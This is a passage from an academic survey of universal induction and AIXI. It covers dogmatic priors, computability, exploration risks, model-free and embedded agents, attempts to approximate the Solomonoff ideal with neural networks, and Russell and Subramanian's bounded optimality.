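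Finite bounds are possible again when the class of environments is finite. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, study an agent that acts as though it were in the most rewarding environment consistent with its history. If the agent considers ten deterministic environments, one of which is the true one, observations can refute its current choice at most nine times. The class of all computable environments is infinite, so counting environments in this way gives no finite bound.

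### Dogmatic priors

A bad choice of universal machine costs a predictor a fixed number of bits, and with enough data it recovers. Leike and Hutter show that an agent may never recover. Take any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, and define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. At the first departure from $\pi$, it starts to pay 0 and does so forever. Then form the new mixture

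$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This mixture is still universal, like the earlier one that predicted ones. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components give every observation the same probability, so no observation can shift weight between them. The agent therefore always assigns probability $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ to getting zero reward if it departs from $\pi$, which makes a departure worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. As long as the expected reward of $\pi$ under $\xi$ is more than $\varepsilon$, following $\pi$ is the only optimal choice.

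With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that deviating from $\pi$ would be ruinous. It therefore follows $\pi$ forever, even if $\pi$ gives a reward of 0.02 per step and some other action would give 1. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic. In one of their examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. The dogmatic version of AIXI keeps following $\pi$ and does worse than random guessing, even though its beliefs come from a universal prior.

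A handicap of about seven bits is enough for this, and the damage can be permanent. The predictor that expected ones put a handicap of 1,671 bits on every other hypothesis, yet it recovered after about 500 errors. Requiring short interpreters in both directions would have excluded that predictor's machine, but it doesn't clearly exclude the dogmatic machine. Programs for the ordinary machine need only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, and simulating the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes little more than a description of $\pi$, which may be as simple as "do nothing".

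If the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choices, and AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences. For any finite lifetime longer than one step, the problem is at least as bad as it was for predictors. Every policy is uniquely optimal, on the histories it can produce, for some universal prior. There is even a single universal prior under which all policies are equally good for $m$ steps. The universal machine that defines this prior scrambles the agent's first $m$ actions with a random key contained in the program, so the actions don't change the agent's expected reward.

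Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but no theorem guarantees that AIXI will overcome the effect of choosing one. They allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to the choice of machine.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property, so it gives no reason to prefer AIXI, even though it seems more objective than the average because its definition doesn't involve the prior.

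Suppose someone offers a policy $\tilde\pi$ as an improvement on $\pi$. The two must choose different actions after some history that both could produce. Some environment reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. $\pi$ does better in this environment, so $\tilde\pi$ is not an improvement everywhere. Every policy, even one that always does nothing, has such a "buddy" environment against any rival. The buddy needs only finitely many states, so the criterion still rules out no policy when the class is restricted to finite-state environments.

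AIXI still maximises average reward under its own prior, which is its Legg–Hutter score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no optimality property left that is both non-trivial and independent of the choice of universal machine. Their conclusion applies to the class of all computable environments, but in some smaller classes a Bayesian agent does well whatever its prior. One such class is the ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to any state. The Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class if the agent also looks further and further ahead as it ages. Ergodicity and the growing horizon both help the agent explore, because a mistake never closes off part of the environment and a longer horizon makes information more valuable.

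### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ideal agent can guide practical research only if it is at least limit-computable, meaning that some program's successive guesses converge to its actions. The Solomonoff predictor's forecasts meet this condition, but AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter originally defined it, fails to meet it on some universal machines.

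One cause is the definition of value, which counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues without further reward. Under the original definition, the agent prefers the second action because the first has a value of zero. Computing such values requires judging whether an environment will continue forever, which is harder than taking a limit. This difficulty disappears if we count every reward received before the end, or if the agent has a fixed lifetime.

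Exact ties between actions cause further trouble. Better and better estimates will eventually separate two actions whose values differ, but they can never establish that two values are equal. An agent that only has to come within some $\varepsilon$ of the best value doesn't need to detect ties. Leike and Hutter prove that such near-optimal versions of AIXI are limit-computable, for a fixed lifetime or with the corrected definition of value.

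No version of AIXI is computable. If a program could compute its actions, an environment could run that program and give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent did what the program predicted, then 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI would learn to expect a reward of 0 from the predicted actions. But it also gives this environment a positive weight, so it would eventually prefer to deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

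"Near-optimal" here means close to the best value according to $\xi$. The approximation therefore inherits the designer's choice of prior, and a near-optimal version of a dogmatic agent can be just as dogmatic.

### AIQI and the cost of constant exploration

AIXI plans with a model of its environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, construct AIQI, an agent that has no such model. AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture of return predictors to predict the return of each available action, which is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps. It chooses at random with a fixed probability $\tau$, and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted return.

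Kim and Lee prove that with probability one the gap between AIQI's value and the best possible value eventually falls to a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ and stays there. For geometric discounting with factor $\gamma$, the conditions are:

- The exploration rate $\tau$ is at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$.
- The agent rounds returns to a scale with at least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ levels.
- Rewards after the first $H$ steps make up at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ of the value.
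- Each mixture learns from returns spaced at least $H+\log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ steps apart.
- Each mixture contains the true distribution of the returns that AIQI itself will obtain.

For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, this means at most one random choice in 1,000 steps, 1,000 levels, returns over 66 steps and a spacing of 104. These numbers are modest, but the theorem gives no bound on how long the gap takes to close. With two actions, that exploration rate produces a particular unattractive action about once in 2,000 steps, and three in a row about once in eight billion. If reaching the reward requires such a run and the prior contains no information about it, AIQI will take about that long to find it. Raising $\tau$ shortens the search but loosens the tolerance.

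The last condition, called a grain of truth, is the most demanding. AIQI's returns depend on its policy, its policy depends on its predictions, and the mixture that makes the predictions must already contain the right answer. The standard solution is a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. It answers at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. So AIQI fixes AIXI's failure to explore, but it is not much closer to a program that anyone could run.

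AIQI also lacks a guarantee that AIXI has when learning from a record of another agent's behaviour. Hutter proved that if any policy becomes optimal after learning from such a record, AIXI does too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can remain suboptimal because it may learn what each action was worth to the other agent, given how that agent went on to behave.

### Agents inside their environment

AIXI's formalism places the agent outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares this to a person playing a video game. AIXI's hypotheses are semicomputable environments, but AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. A world that contains another AIXI is therefore not guaranteed to be among its hypotheses, so the theorems that assume the true environment is among them don't apply.

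The obvious fix is to have a universal predictor treat the agent's actions and observations as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and test it in what may be the simplest possible environment, which has no observations and returns each action, a 0 or a 1, as the reward. The earlier result about predicting copied bits applies here, with actions in place of the arbitrary bits. For some sequence of actions, the predictor never fully learns that the environment copies them. Rescaling the forecasts, which solved the earlier problem, also restores learning in every deterministic environment. However, the failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, whereas joint AIXI chooses its own, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would ever produce a sequence that causes the failure.

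When two learning agents meet, each can add the missing hypothesis, the other's policy, to its list. But doing so may change its own best policy, and the other's list is then out of date. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) solves this circular problem with a "reflective universal inductor", a mixture over programs that can query an oracle about whether the mixture's own probability for the next bit exceeds a given number. The paper proves that a consistent oracle of this kind exists. The inductor's hypotheses can then include worlds that contain agents using the same inductor, so each agent can learn to predict the other.

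Because such an agent also predicts its own actions, it can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it can expect the copy to cooperate if it cooperates, whereas an agent that regards its choice as independent of the copy's would defect. In this construction, programs may make only a bounded number of oracle calls per action, so the agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, while agents with reflective oracles can plan over an infinite horizon.

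A grain of truth also does not ensure exploration. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents' predictions converge on the histories that occur, and that the agents' behaviour approaches a best response to their own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no agent takes, and the equilibrium reflects the true relations between the agents only under further conditions.

### Whether an agent should explore everything

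The remedy for AIXI's failure in the limit is more exploration, but some actions are irreversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, either cause any given event or reach a point after which it can no longer cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act to reach that state.

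The proof relies on such an agent having to try everything infinitely often. If recognisable opportunities for some dangerous course of action keep coming up, and each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, it will eventually be destroyed. At a chance of 1 per cent per attempt, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 attempts. The theorem assumes that no sequence of actions leads to near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. For all existing asymptotically optimal agents, the conclusion holds even without this assumption.

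None of this prevents the agent from being asymptotically optimal under either definition, because both compare it with the best policy from its present position. Once every policy earns zero, the agent's policy is as good as any. In the two-lever example, an agent that breaks the machine at its first step is optimal from the second step on, while one that cautiously keeps earning 0.5 may not be.

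The theorem is also about the limit and does not specify when the disaster would happen. A bounded agent's working life could end long before its exploration became fatal or found anything useful. The practical difficulty is that the definition gives a designer no reason to prefer the agent that explores carefully.

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human operator. The more information Mentee expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. They tested Mentee in a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, where it outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically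 optimal agents.

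## Whether a buildable system can approximate the ideal

A buildable system can only approximate the Solomonoff predictor or AIXI. The obvious method is to limit the programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes a version that keeps only programs of at most $L$ bits and runs each for at most $T$ steps. The bounded prior $M_{L,T}(x)$ is the total weight of those programs whose output begins with $x$ within $T$ steps. A computer can calculate it exactly, and it rises to the unbounded prior $M(x)$ as both limits grow.

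Like Legg's small program, this method of running every program is far too slow. A 100-bit program is only as long as a dozen characters of text, but running every program up to that length for 1,000 steps each would take about 80 million years at $10^{18}$ steps per second. A system that works on realistic data has to do something else, such as search selectively or train a neural network.

Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no buildable system keeps the full guarantee, which is part of what Premise 3 claims. A defender of the ideal can still hold that a system does better the closer it comes to the ideal.

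### AIXI as the upper end of a scale

*From AGI to ASI*, by a group at Google DeepMind that includes Hutter, Legg and Wyeth, makes the best current case for this view. It describes machine intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at its upper end. Some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and provably improve with more computation. The paper compares the theory to thermodynamics, which also doesn't immediately translate into a design for a modern combustion engine.

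Comparing AIXI to the Carnot limit is fair in that neither is a recipe for building a system, but the comparison overstates how useful AIXI is for measuring progress. Engineers can calculate the Carnot limit for an engine and measure how far the engine falls short of it, but nobody can calculate how well AIXI would do in a realistic environment. We therefore do not know how close any real system comes to the ideal.

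The group also argues that present methods lead in this direction. Suppose a neural network trains on sequences from many sources, source $i$ supplies a fraction $w_i$ of them, and training minimises log loss. The forecasts with the lowest expected loss are then those of the Bayesian mixture with weights $w_i$. If a tenth of the training strings alternate and the rest come from a fair coin, the best forecast after 0101 gives a 0 a probability of 0.82, as in the earlier example. A large enough network can learn to make that forecast without being programmed to use Bayes's rule. If the sources are all programs, weighted by length, the best forecasts are those of the Solomonoff predictor. Training a large model on the internet can then count as a bounded version of Solomonoff prediction, and adding a planner would give something like AIXI.

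The mathematics here is sound, but it applies to any collection of sources. A network trained on chess games, for example, approaches the best predictor of chess games. Whether the mix of sources on the internet usefully resembles a universal prior is a separate, empirical question. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* objects that a language model gets its scores from a learned function, whereas a bounded Solomonoff predictor gets them from actual programs that reproduce the context. The mechanisms do differ, but different mechanisms can produce the same forecasts, so the objection doesn't settle how close the forecasts are.

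The DeepMind group concedes that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains. It also concedes that a more specialised system, such as a large Transformer, may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark. AIXI is sure to win only eventually, as the set of tasks broadens, and only if it has the same training data. The group grants that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and calls its own arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

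A more modest defence treats AIXI as a model to study. Researchers who take this view accept many of the complaints about its realism but want to see them turned into theorems. They argue that nobody knows in detail how future AI systems will cope with limited computation, so a model that leaves those details out is worth studying. Work of this kind produced the results on dogmatic priors and on joint AIXI. This defence doesn't require any real system to be close to AIXI, but each result then needs its own argument before it applies to a machine with a finite lifetime.

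### A rule that consults every strategy

One objection to approximation concerns the structure of the ideal. It runs as follows:

1. There is a class of strategies that an agent could carry out, such as all computable predictors, or all programs that answer within a second.
2. The ideal is a rule that consults every strategy in the class and gives the most weight to those that have done best so far. It does about as well as the best of them because it has access to them all.
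3. The rule itself is not in the class.
4. Any agent that someone builds is a single member of the class. If it averages over models or penalises complexity, it does so inside that one strategy.
5. So the ideal adds to the individual strategies only what no buildable agent can do.
6. Closeness to the ideal therefore cannot explain why one buildable agent does better than another.

Premise 3 follows from Putnam's argument when the class consists of all computable predictors. With a time limit, we can see the premise directly, because running a million one-second programs one after another takes more than eleven days.

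An excellent weather forecaster's predictions probably agree well with the rule "ask every possible forecaster and trust those with the best records". But she doesn't ask any of them, and the rule doesn't explain what she does well.

Premise 4 is correct, but the inference to 5 is too strong. A mixture of a million predictors is one program, but the person who writes it benefits from knowing how mixtures behave. The regret bound guarantees that a mixture with equal weights will lose at most 20 bits more than the best of the million, whichever that turns out to be. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly suggest that a general AI system could aim for their regret bound, at least against rivals that use far less computation than it does. A system that has enough compute to run a million small models can approach that kind of guarantee against each of them.

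However, the 20 bits come from dominance, which holds for any list of hypotheses. The designer needs only a theorem about mixtures and a list short enough to run. The objection therefore succeeds against the part specific to *universal* induction, which is the list of all programs.

### Chess and pi

Chess seems to be a counterexample. A program that followed the minimax rule would play perfectly, but it would need far too much computation, because it would have to examine every possible continuation to the end of the game, assuming that each side always chooses its best move. With about 35 legal moves in a position, looking four moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately) means examining 1.5 million positions, and looking 80 moves ahead means about $10^{123}$. Yet a program that searches a few moves ahead and then estimates who stands better can play well. Its designers took its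 structure from minimax, which also defines what the estimate should approximate, the result of perfect play from that position. In the same way, designers might take from AIXI the division of an agent into a predictor and a planner.

Critics can reply that many procedures converge to the same ideal but perform very differently when stopped early. A chess program that scores every unfinished game as a draw converges to perfect play as its search deepens. If it looks only four moves ahead, however, it scores most of its options the same, so it may give away its queen when no checkmate is near. A program that searches to the same depth with a good evaluation function plays better, but minimax does not supply that function.

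The number π makes the point without any uncertainty about who is playing well. Leibniz's series is

$$\pi=4\left(1-\tfrac13+\tfrac15-\tfrac17+\tfrac19-\cdots\right),$$

and its first five terms give 3.340. Machin's formula is

$$\pi=16\arctan\tfrac15-4\arctan\tfrac1{239},\qquad \arctan x=x-\tfrac{x^3}{3}+\tfrac{x^5}{5}-\cdots.$$

Machin's formula gives π as 3.14162 using three terms of the series for its first arctangent and one term for its second. Leibniz's series needs about 35,000 terms to come as close. Both methods are exact in the limit, and so is a method that answers 0 for the first billion steps and then switches to Machin's formula. The limit therefore doesn't explain why Machin's formula is so much better than Leibniz's series. It is better because each power of 1/5 in its first series is 25 times smaller than the one before.

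*From AGI to ASI* supports the rejoinder's factual claims. It notes that giving brute-force search more computation fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess. Progress has come from searching more efficiently, with better priors, heuristics and learned estimates of value. A designer has to choose these, and knowing the limit does not determine which to choose.

Chess supports a weaker claim, that an ideal can suggest a useful division of labour. Showing this in each case requires building the resulting design and comparing it with others.

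### Approximations that predict badly

Many procedures converge to the same ideal, and there are also many universal predictors, one for each choice of universal machine. Sterkenburg argues that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and finite limits.

We can choose a machine that makes a rule for forecasting rain from horoscopes available at once and everything else only much later. If we stop the computation before it reaches anything else, we are left with the horoscope rule. The same computation, if allowed to continue, would converge to the forecasts of a universal predictor.

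Sterkenburg argues that the claim that machine learning is approaching the Solomonoff predictor has no content, because we could describe any set of methods this way. The theory has perhaps inspired particular researchers, but that is a matter of psychology. As advice, he thinks, "approximate the ideal" amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks "did we need all this math for that?" Advocates would add that one should weight the hypotheses by simplicity, but this gives no guidance until someone says which description languages are legitimate.

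The argument depends on choosing the machine after seeing the method. If engineers fix a machine in advance, only the limits $L$ and $T$ remain free, and the horoscope rule no longer qualifies. This reply is reasonable, and researchers who run experiments do have to fix a language. Sterkenburg answers that the reasons for preferring one machine will look very much like reasons for a particular inductive bias. Fixing the machine also excludes too much, because no neural network is literally $M_{L,T}$ for any $L$ and $T$. We therefore need some other measure of how close a network comes to the ideal.

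Regret against the ideal is the natural candidate, but it has an awkward property. Let $L_A$, $L_B$ and $L_M$ be the total log losses of two practical predictors and the Solomonoff predictor on the same data. Then

$$(L_A-L_M)-(L_B-L_M)=L_A-L_B.$$

The ideal cancels. Whoever ranks two predictors by their distance from the ideal on some data gets the same order as someone who has never heard of the ideal and simply compares their losses. The remaining question is which data to test them on. (One could weight the test sequences by the universal prior, as the Legg–Hutter score does with environments.)

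The ideal is more useful for showing that a predictor can be improved. The length of any program that reproduces the data is an upper bound on the ideal's loss, up to a constant that depends on the choice of machine. *The program is still there* (2026) describes OMNIS, a search engine for such programs. Without training or randomness, it enumerates programs built from 18 basic operations and predicts by a vote in which shorter programs have more weight. Its results include a 74.5-bit program for Rule 30, a cellular automaton whose output looks random. A predictor that treats 250 bits of this output as coin tosses has a loss of 250 bits, at least 175 more than the program's length. An engineer can infer from such a gap that the predictor has missed a pattern. But the method cannot prove that a predictor is close to the ideal, because failing to find a short program does not show that none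 exists.

### Training on the output of random programs

Researchers have nevertheless built systems with the ideal in mind. *From AGI to ASI* cites MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, as a more sophisticated approximation of AIXI than brute-force search, but says that practical algorithms that scale remain elusive. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues applied the argument about training mixtures directly. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, Grau-Moya's team generated random programs, ran them under a time limit and trained a neural network to predict their output. The network also did well on the output of algorithms that were not used in training.

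Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, changed one part of this recipe. Instead of drawing programs from a fixed distribution, they trained a second network to write them. Each round has three steps:

1. The generator writes a batch of programs in a minimal universal programming language.
2. A simulated machine runs the programs, with random input, and produces sequences of bytes.
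3. The learner trains to predict the sequences, and the generator receives a reward for programs that helped.

Most of the design work went into the reward. Rewarding programs for being hard to predict fails, because random bytes are as hard to predict as possible and the learner gains nothing from them. Several rewards were tried, and the final one is high when a program's output would move the learner's parameters in roughly the direction they have recently been moving. It is low for sequences the learner has mastered, which hardly move the parameters, and for noise, which moves them in no consistent direction. A further term keeps the generator close to a prior that favours short programs, much as Solomonoff's does.

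The learner never trained on natural data, though the researchers used its loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. They then measured its loss on unseen text, images, sound and other data. As they used more computation, the loss fell towards a floor, following a power law. The table uses their exponents to show what share of the loss above the floor a tenfold increase in computation removes. It gives the same figure for published models that trained directly on natural data.

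| Data | Self-play | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 25% | 10–20% |
| Small colour images | 28% | 14–21% |
| Speech (8-bit) | 45% | 24–28% |
| Formal proofs | 26% | 32% |
| C source code | 23% | 32% |
| DNA | 63% | 2–13% |

These figures are rates of improvement, not levels of performance. A learner that has never seen any text can't know who wrote *Hamlet*, so Cowsik and colleagues expect the prediction error under self-play to level off at a higher value. The models also had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Even so, training only on program outputs made the networks steadily better at predicting photographs and speech.

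The most important comparison here is with a fixed, Solomonoff-style prior over the same programs, which is closer to the ideal as Solomonoff defined it. The version using this prior improved much more slowly and showed little ability to learn a new task from examples, whereas the self-play model reached nearly 100 per cent on three such tasks, including reversing a string. Part of the reason is that random programs rarely do anything interesting. Among 164 million programs from the fixed prior, the researchers found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. The self-play generator had written programs for all of these by round 512, while the fixed prior would need more than 53,000 rounds on average to produce any one of them.

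Both versions could draw on every program in the language, so universality cannot explain the difference between them. The difference came from a good way of deciding where to search among those programs, which the researchers found by trial and error. This result illustrates the pi argument in a working system. A third model, trained on artificial grammars, did better than self-play on text and code, where its built-in bias suits the data, and worse on images, music and speech. That fits Sterkenburg's advice to think about inductive bias, but it also suggests that a broad space of programs helps when the designer doesn't know what data to expect.

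Self-play can also prepare a model for ordinary training. A 24-million-parameter model prepared this way converged after 320 million tokens of audio instead of 496 million, and after 421 million tokens of images instead of 588 million. Its lead had shrunk considerably by the end of training, and the comparison excludes the computation used for self-play.

### An objective with a guarantee in the limit

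Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, kept ordinary training data but changed the training objective to minimising the length of a message that describes the network and then the data given the network. This is the same sum of model length and misfit that Solomonoff used in his 2009 account. The length of a network is hard to measure, because counting every weight at full precision makes even a trivial function look enormously complex if a large network computes it.

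Shaw and colleagues solve this by showing that a Transformer can run programs. One part of its input holds the program, and the weights act as an interpreter that simulates a Turing machine. A coding scheme can therefore describe such a network in little more than the length of the program it runs. If it does so for every program, then as the network's layers and context grow, the shortest message is at most a constant longer than under any other scheme of this type. Shaw and colleagues call such objectives asymptotically optimal. They prove that one such objective, which uses a prior that favors weights clustered around a few values, is also suitable for standard training methods.

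Researchers tested the new training objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly, but their accuracy differed on longer strings, where guessing gives 50 per cent. A network with ordinary training scored 56.4 per cent. One trained on the new objective from a random start scored 60.4 per cent and took 2.8 million bits to describe. The researchers also compiled a parity program into a network's weights by hand. That network scored 100 per cent and took about 870 bits to describe.

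The objective ranked the two networks correctly, and their values differed by a factor of more than 3,000. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a measure derived from the theory can identify a good design at a finite size. But the training method did not find the good network, even though that network scored better on the objective. In a simpler experiment with a two-layer network, the prior collapsed to a single cluster during training, which seemed to be part of the problem. The theorem concerns the minimum of the objective and gives no method for reaching it.

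The theorem does not explain the correct ranking either. It holds only up to an additive constant, so an objective that added three million bits for the hand-compiled network would also satisfy it but would reverse the ranking. Shaw and colleagues got a useful objective because they chose a sensible prior over weights. They acknowledge that the guarantees are not enough to ensure good performance in practice, and they recommend flexible priors that are not tied to one Turing machine.

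The analysis gives designers some specific advice. If every layer has its own weights, the guaranteed description length grows with the number of layers, even when the program stays the same. Sharing weights between layers prevents this growth, and rounding the weights and adapting the length of the program's input brings the guaranteed length close to the ideal. An engineer could test whether networks built this way generalise better.

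### The simplicity bias of neural networks

Ordinary neural networks may already behave somewhat like universal induction, even though nobody designed them to. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study in which Chris Mingard and colleagues looked for this tendency in untrained networks. They repeatedly gave a network random weights and noted which Boolean function it computed. A Boolean function of seven bits, for example, has 128 possible inputs, so we can write its outputs as a string of 128 bits and measure how well the string compresses. The probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is a measure of complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a standard method that exploits repeated passages. A function with a complexity of 20 bits would therefore turn up about a million times as often as one with a complexity of 40. The result hardly depended on how they drew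 the random weights.

Mingard and colleagues describe Lempel–Ziv complexity as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and see a qualitative similarity between the neural network and Solomonoff induction, since both allow every hypothesis and give exponentially more weight to simpler ones. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important but doubts that the comparison adds anything to it. The network has a particular bias, which matches a particular compression method and seems to suit a good deal of real data. Explaining why the network generalises requires saying which kinds of data suit this bias and which don't, and calling the bias a proxy for the universal prior doesn't do that.

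A one-line program can compute parity in almost any language, but the Transformers in Shaw and colleagues' experiment did barely better than chance on longer strings. Those networks therefore did not have a general preference for short programs.

Ebtekar and colleagues are more hopeful, and cite a theorem by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues about a possible cause of a bias toward simple functions. In a wide network, a disproportionate share of the possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A narrow network resembles a small circuit, which is something like a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the bias extends to all short programs or what happens under practical training methods. They also concede that, by the counting argument, a network that fits its training data could still do anything on new inputs, even if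 the data came from a universal prior. The good results in the experiments with random programs must therefore come partly from the network's own bias, and they propose studying that bias in untrained networks.

A theorem in Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connects the theory to statistical models with continuous parameters, under some technical conditions. They construct one program that samples parameter settings more and more finely as the data arrive, and so gives every string nearly the probability that the full Bayesian model gives it. The two differ by a factor of at most $e^{\pi^2/6}$, or about 2.4 bits. By dominance, the Solomonoff predictor's loss is then at most a constant more than that of the Bayesian model. For $n$ independent observations, this implies a bound of the form

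$$-\ln M(x_{1:n})\le nL_n+\lambda\ln n+\text{smaller terms},$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss at the best parameter setting, and $\lambda$ measures the model's effective complexity. In well-behaved models, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. The inequality shows that the ideal does about as well as the model or better. To show that a model is close to the ideal, we would need an inequality in the other direction, and this one would hold even if the model were very poor.

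### Evidence that would count

Universal induction would help to explain a network's success if it predicted what the network learns easily. To test this, a researcher could fix a programming language, write programs of 50, 100 and 200 bits, and measure a trained network's total log loss on each program's output, without further training. The Solomonoff predictor for that language would have a total log loss, in bits, of at most about the program's length. If the network's losses also rose in step with program length, across many types of sequence, that would be good evidence for this explanation. The test should include sequences that have short programs but no long repeated passages, such as the binary digits of π. These have low Kolmogorov complexity but high Lempel–Ziv complexity, so the network's losses on them would indicate which measure better predicts what it learns easily.

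To show that the ideal *guided* a design, we need a choice that someone made because of the theory and that works better than alternatives using the same compute. Sharing weights between layers could pass this test. Self-play over programs nearly passes, but its advantage over the fixed prior came from the reward, and the comparison with grammars changed several things at once. A cleaner experiment would run self-play twice with the same reward and compute, once in a universal language and once in a language too weak to express every computation, perhaps one whose loops can only repeat a fixed number of times. The weaker language might do just as well, since the simulated machine already stops every program after a bounded output. That result would suggest that the benefit came from the variety of programs rather than from universality.

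## Standards of optimality for agents with limited computation

The theorems about universal induction and AIXI don't account for the computation an agent needs, which leaves that problem to whoever builds a system. A standard of optimality can instead include limits on computation from the start, by comparing an agent only with other programs that could run on the same machine. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) develops such a standard, called bounded optimality.

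### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian began by rejecting several older definitions of rational behaviour. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, as if choosing took no time, so no such agent can exist in any interesting environment. A "calculatively rational" agent eventually finds that action. Their example is a chess program that picks the right move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long. Another definition requires an agent to choose the best computation before each decision, but that choice also takes time and is often harder than the decision itself. Designers control programs rather than single actions or computations, so Russell and Subramanian proposed to optimise the program.

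Take a machine $M$, the finite set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs it can run, and a set of environments, each with a probability $p(E)$. Running a program $l$ on $M$ in environment $E$ produces a history, and $V(l,M,E)$ is the value of that history to the designer. If the program takes too long, the delay affects the history and lowers $V$. A bounded-optimal program is one that attains the maximum in

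$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}\sum_E p(E)\,V(l,M,E).$$

For any given task, some program always has the best expected score on a finite machine, because the machine can hold only finitely many different programs. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and at least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess.

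AIXI maximises a sum of the same form, but it uses the universal prior for $p$ and chooses among all policies, including those that no machine could carry out in time, or at all.

In the paper's smallest example, an agent has three rules for choosing an action. The first takes 2 seconds and yields an average value of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment in the first ten seconds, and the agent then acts on the best recommendation it has. If it runs the rules in order, the first finishes at 2 seconds and the second at 7, but the third can't finish before the deadline. The expected value is $0.5\times0.2+0.3\times0.5=0.25$. No other selection or order does better, although the second rule alone does equally well. The third rule alone has an expected value of only 0.21, because it usually finishes too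 late.

The best program depends on the machine and the environment. On a machine twice as fast, the third rule alone achieves a value of 0.455, and the first two in order achieve 0.375. On the original machine, if the deadline always falls within the first five seconds, the best possible value is 0.12, which the first rule achieves by itself.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads postal codes and sorts letters, where the next letter may arrive before the machine has finished with the last. They had 40 neural networks to choose from, and the slower ones were more accurate. On the same hardware, a well-chosen sequence of networks beat the best single network by about 7 per cent at the best arrival rate. The sequence did better because a quick network supplies an answer in case the next letter comes early. Finding the best sequence takes on the order of a million steps.

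They prove a bound for the case where the agent's designer must learn the rules and their qualities from examples. If each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.04. With three rules and a 1 per cent chance of failure for each rule and each estimate, this bound holds with probability at least 94 per cent. The number of examples needed is finite and grows only polynomially as the tolerances shrink.

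The critics' argument does not apply to bounded optimality, because nothing in its definition goes to infinity. The definition assigns a value to every program that a machine can run, over the time that the program runs.

But $V$ alone determines the ranking. When we compare two programs by their distance from the optimum, the optimum cancels, just as the Solomonoff predictor cancels when we compare regrets.

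The definition also counts the agent's computation but not the designer's. Nobody can search a set of programs when the number of programs in it has 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian could prove their sorter optimal because they allowed only sequences of ready-made networks.

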